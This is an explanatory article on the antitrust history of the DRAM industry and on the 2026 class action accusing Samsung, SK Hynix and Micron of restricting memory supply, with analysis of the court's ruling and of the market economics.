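Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from deciding by itself to sell less, even if the company expects its rivals to do the same. Courts call this conscious parallelism. A 2020 ruling on DRAM, published on FindLaw as *In re*, compares it to two gas stations on opposite corners that change their prices almost in unison. Courts tolerate the practice because it is nearly unavoidable in a market with few sellers, where each has to consider what the others will do.

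Plaintiffs who have no witness to an agreement must show that companies acted in parallel and then point to further facts, called plus factors, that suggest the companies agreed beforehand. One plus factor is behavior so risky that no reasonable firm would try it without knowing its rivals would follow. To survive an early motion to dismiss, plaintiffs need only show that a conspiracy is plausible, not that it is more likely than independent decisions.

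DRAM makers had explicitly agreed to fix prices before. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), Samsung conspired with other makers from April 1999 to June 2002 to fix the prices that Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway paid. Its employees met or talked with competitors, agreed on price levels, issued matching quotations, and exchanged sales information to check that everyone complied.

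| Maker | US criminal fine | Plea or sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | $160 million | October 2004 |
| Hynix, now SK Hynix | $185 million | May 2005 |
| Samsung | $300 million | November 2005 |
| Elpida | $84 million | January 2006 |

Prosecutors also charged 18 individuals, and executives from all four companies accepted prison terms of four to ten months, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). The fines totaled more than $730 million, a little under a tenth of DRAM makers' US sales in 2004.

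Micron agreed to cooperate in the government's case in exchange for amnesty from criminal charges, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006), which announces a civil suit by 34 states. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) is therefore wrong to list Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty, although one of its regional sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by withholding and altering documents. European regulators fined nine makers a total of €331 million over a DRAM cartel and spared Micron because it had revealed the cartel to them, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010).

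Private buyers sued too. One class action from 2002 ended in a $345 million settlement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

### The lawsuit over supply in 2016 and 2017

In 2018 consumers accused the three remaining makers of restricting output rather than agreeing on prices. They alleged that Samsung had pursued market share until the price of a DRAM chip had fallen from $2.50 in 2014 to $1.00 in 2016, and then changed course. In March 2016, Micron told investors it would be "foolish" to be the first to cut capacity. Samsung reduced supply in the third quarter of that year, Micron and SK Hynix did the same in the fourth, and prices rose by 350%.

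The district court accepted that the makers had acted in parallel, but it twice found no convincing sign of an agreement. The makers had discussed supply on earnings calls and at investor presentations in answer to direct questions, and their remarks were just as consistent with independent decisions. The plaintiffs also claimed that Samsung had leaked a planned price increase to an analyst to encourage its rivals. The court answered that one company's attempt to start a conspiracy is not a conspiracy. It added that rivals with a prior agreement would hardly have waited to see what happened while Samsung cut alone and lost profits.

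In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. Companies that had bought DRAM directly from the makers then dropped their own appeal, according to *Making History*, a brochure from Samsung's law firm, O'Melveny.

Another reason to doubt the plaintiffs' account is that the makers raised their DRAM capital spending by 81% in 2017, in the middle of the period when they were allegedly restricting supply. A cartel could restrict output while building capacity for later, but the new capacity would make the cartel harder to sustain.

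### The lawsuit over the 2026 shortage

The latest suit, filed on June 25, 2026, covers the makers' conduct since late 2022. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of using the growth of HBM as a pretext for cutting ordinary DRAM. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs calling the makers' behavior "contrary to all economic and business logic". TechSpot reports that they also argue that in a competitive market at least one maker would have raised output to win sales, and the others would have had to respond.

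That argument is weaker in a market with three large sellers, because Samsung and SK Hynix each lose revenue by expanding when demand elasticity is low. It is stronger for Micron, which has a smaller share, but Micron's spending plans also showed the clearest growth.

In November, Judge Noël Wise nonetheless refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the companies' claim that it repeated the 2018 suit. The fullest account of her reasoning is LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). At this stage she had to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The last column of the table gives reasons each maker might have had to limit capacity without any agreement.

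| Allegation | Judge's view | Possible independent reason |
|---|---|---|
| All three cut production within about five months in 2022 and 2023 | Parallel conduct | Falling prices and months of unsold stock |
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Parallel, but not enough by itself | HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
| They signed long HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK Hynix refused them for ordinary DRAM | Suggests an agreement | Prices of ordinary DRAM were rising quickly |
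| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories | Suggests an agreement | Losses in the slump and low demand forecasts |
| All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, an older type of DRAM | Suggests an agreement | Chinese competition in older chips |
| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement | Buyers were ordering more than they needed |

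James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, had noted in July that the plaintiffs were relying on HBM to prove an agreement that courts had twice declined to find. The judge found that the move to HBM did not help the plaintiffs without the other allegations, since the complaint itself described HBM as the more profitable product. She also gave no weight to the makers' statements to investors or their meetings at trade conferences, and treated the small number of sellers as neutral.

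She thought no reasonable firm would have committed supply to HBM and failed to expand ordinary DRAM at record prices without a prior agreement. The makers' refusal to sign long-term contracts looks less suspicious given the price forecasts, which gave each maker its own good reason not to lock in a price. By autumn Samsung and SK Hynix had begun signing such contracts.

The judge also counted Micron's December 2025 closure of Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand. The closure hurt people who build or upgrade their own PCs, but Micron could sell the same chips to data centers, so it didn't necessarily reduce the total DRAM supply.

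The plaintiffs are right that none of the makers added much ordinary DRAM capacity in time for the shortage, but once prices had jumped, they couldn't have done so before 2027 or 2028. Their decisions in 2023 and 2024, when Samsung and Micron allegedly delayed or halted new plants, are more revealing. The makers were then losing money or had only just stopped losing it, so they had reason to postpone factories without conspiring.

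The companies say they dropped DDR4 because they feared Chinese competition. The judge observed that this fear "is not in the complaint", and at that stage she was judging only the complaint. The companies can still present evidence for it later in the case, which may make their explanation more convincing.

The customer questionnaires are harder to explain. TechSpot reports that the companies asked buyers how they planned to use the DRAM they ordered. The companies attributed the questions to booming AI demand, and the judge replied that the boom had begun years earlier. That reply isn't entirely convincing, because the severe shortage, which gave buyers their strongest reason to pad orders, began only in late 2025. But a shortage doesn't explain why three rivals would ask almost the same questions at almost the same time. One company might have copied another's form after a customer passed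 it on, or the companies might have discussed the questions with each other. Their emails could show which happened.

The ruling doesn't mean the companies are guilty, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* points out. Their formal answers are due on December 7, and the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027. Caixin's *存储三巨头三星、SK海力士、美光遭反垄断诉讼 美法院驳回撤诉申请* (2026) notes that the court also considered the makers' history of price-fixing. No government appears to have brought its own case over the 2026 shortage.

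### Makers with less to lose

If market power explains the restraint, small makers should have expanded while large ones held back. If makers instead feared a slump, the small ones should have held back too, since a price collapse would hurt them at least as much.

CXMT behaved as a small maker with little market power would, planning to more than double its capacity. Suppose that doubling its output added 9% to the world's supply while its rivals kept their output unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.25, the price and its rivals' revenue would both fall by 29%, but CXMT's revenue would rise by about 42%.

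CXMT has state backing and China wants its own supply of memory, so the company may build even when it expects a poor return. Its expansion therefore doesn't show that an ordinary small company would have done the same.

US export controls also limit how much market share CXMT can take from the three large makers. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced DRAM and flash chips with 128 or more layers. Chinese makers also can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so CXMT has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which adds steps and chances for defects.

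The revenue figures suggest how far behind CXMT is. Its 300,000 wafers a month would be about 13% of world DRAM capacity by the estimate used earlier, but it collects only 9% of the revenue, so each wafer brings in about a third less than the average. Part of that gap comes from the large makers' HBM sales, and the rest probably comes from CXMT's chips holding less data or selling for less. But CXMT is improving. Caixin reported in September that the company had started mass production on its fifth-generation process, with improvements in density, power use and cost.

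YMTC, China's main flash maker, faces similar obstacles. The US put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022, which made it much harder to buy American equipment. In *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), IDC expected both Chinese companies to reach important production milestones in 2026, but also expected the restrictions to keep limiting their access to newer processes.

More companies compete in flash than in DRAM, so flash offers another comparison. Samsung and SK Hynix together had 47% of flash revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Micron, Kioxia, Sandisk, YMTC and a few smaller companies shared the other 53%, so the four larger ones averaged at most about 13% each. At that share and an elasticity of 0.25, each extra unit adds nearly half its price to a maker's revenue.

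Sandisk therefore had less reason than Samsung to protect the market price, but it still spent far more on buybacks than on capex. Caution or shareholder pressure explains that better than market power does. However, Sandisk and Kioxia share factories. If they plan expansions together, their combined market share could be around 26%, enough for extra output to lower their revenue slightly.

Hard drives fit the market-power explanation better, since only Toshiba, the smallest maker, announced a large expansion. Micron's heavy spending does too, since Micron is the smallest of the three big DRAM makers. But SK Hynix was also approving new factories, and by June both it and Samsung had announced large investments, so market share is at best a rough guide to which companies would build.

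### The case against the makers

Critics can object to the results without proving an illegal agreement. IDC analyst Soo Kyoum Kim described memory supply in June as "more controlled than constrained", saying makers were deliberately limiting capacity and letting prices reflect the scarcity. Kim pointed out that the benefits were uneven and doubted whether companies could keep making affordable phones and PCs if memory stayed expensive.

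The 2018 plaintiffs put DRAM at 5% to 25% of the cost of the parts in a phone or computer. If DRAM starts at 10% of that cost and its price quadruples, the parts cost 30% more. If it starts at 25%, they cost 75% more. A company selling a $1,000 phone can absorb some of the increase or use less memory, but a company selling a $150 phone has little profit to give up, and its customers are the least able to pay more.

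The shortage also raised questions about national supply. Howell saw shortages spreading across industries and asked how resilient US supply chains were. In IndustryWeek's *Memory Chips Are in Short Supply* (2026), Jeff Ferry asked why the US wasn't increasing production and warned that the shortage could slow progress and raise costs for American consumers. Governments paid for part of Micron's expansion, so taxpayers have some reason to ask what they are getting in return. If makers leave phone companies short of memory, those companies may turn to the Chinese suppliers that US policy is trying to contain.

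New factories couldn't have helped anyone buying a phone in 2026, so critics who wanted phone and PC companies to have more memory that year have to say which other buyers should have got less.

The makers' best defense is that profits in good years have to cover losses in bad ones. The industry's poor returns between 1996 and 2012 support that argument. If governments took away the profits from shortages but left companies to bear the losses from gluts, investors would fund fewer factories.

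That justifies high profits in a boom, but probably not as high as those of 2026. Suppose a $20 billion factory must earn $2 billion a year on average to satisfy investors, and it loses $2 billion in one year out of four. It must then earn about $3.3 billion in each of the other three, two-thirds more than it would need without the slump. But the average price of DRAM nearly quadrupled in a year, and Micron's free cash flow in the quarter to September 2026 was $33.2 billion, nearly six times its net loss for the whole of fiscal 2023.

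A severe glut after 2028 could still wipe out much of what the makers have gained. In the meantime, contracts limit what Micron's largest customers pay, while people buying phones and laptops have no such protection and pay more during the shortage with no promise of lower prices afterwards.
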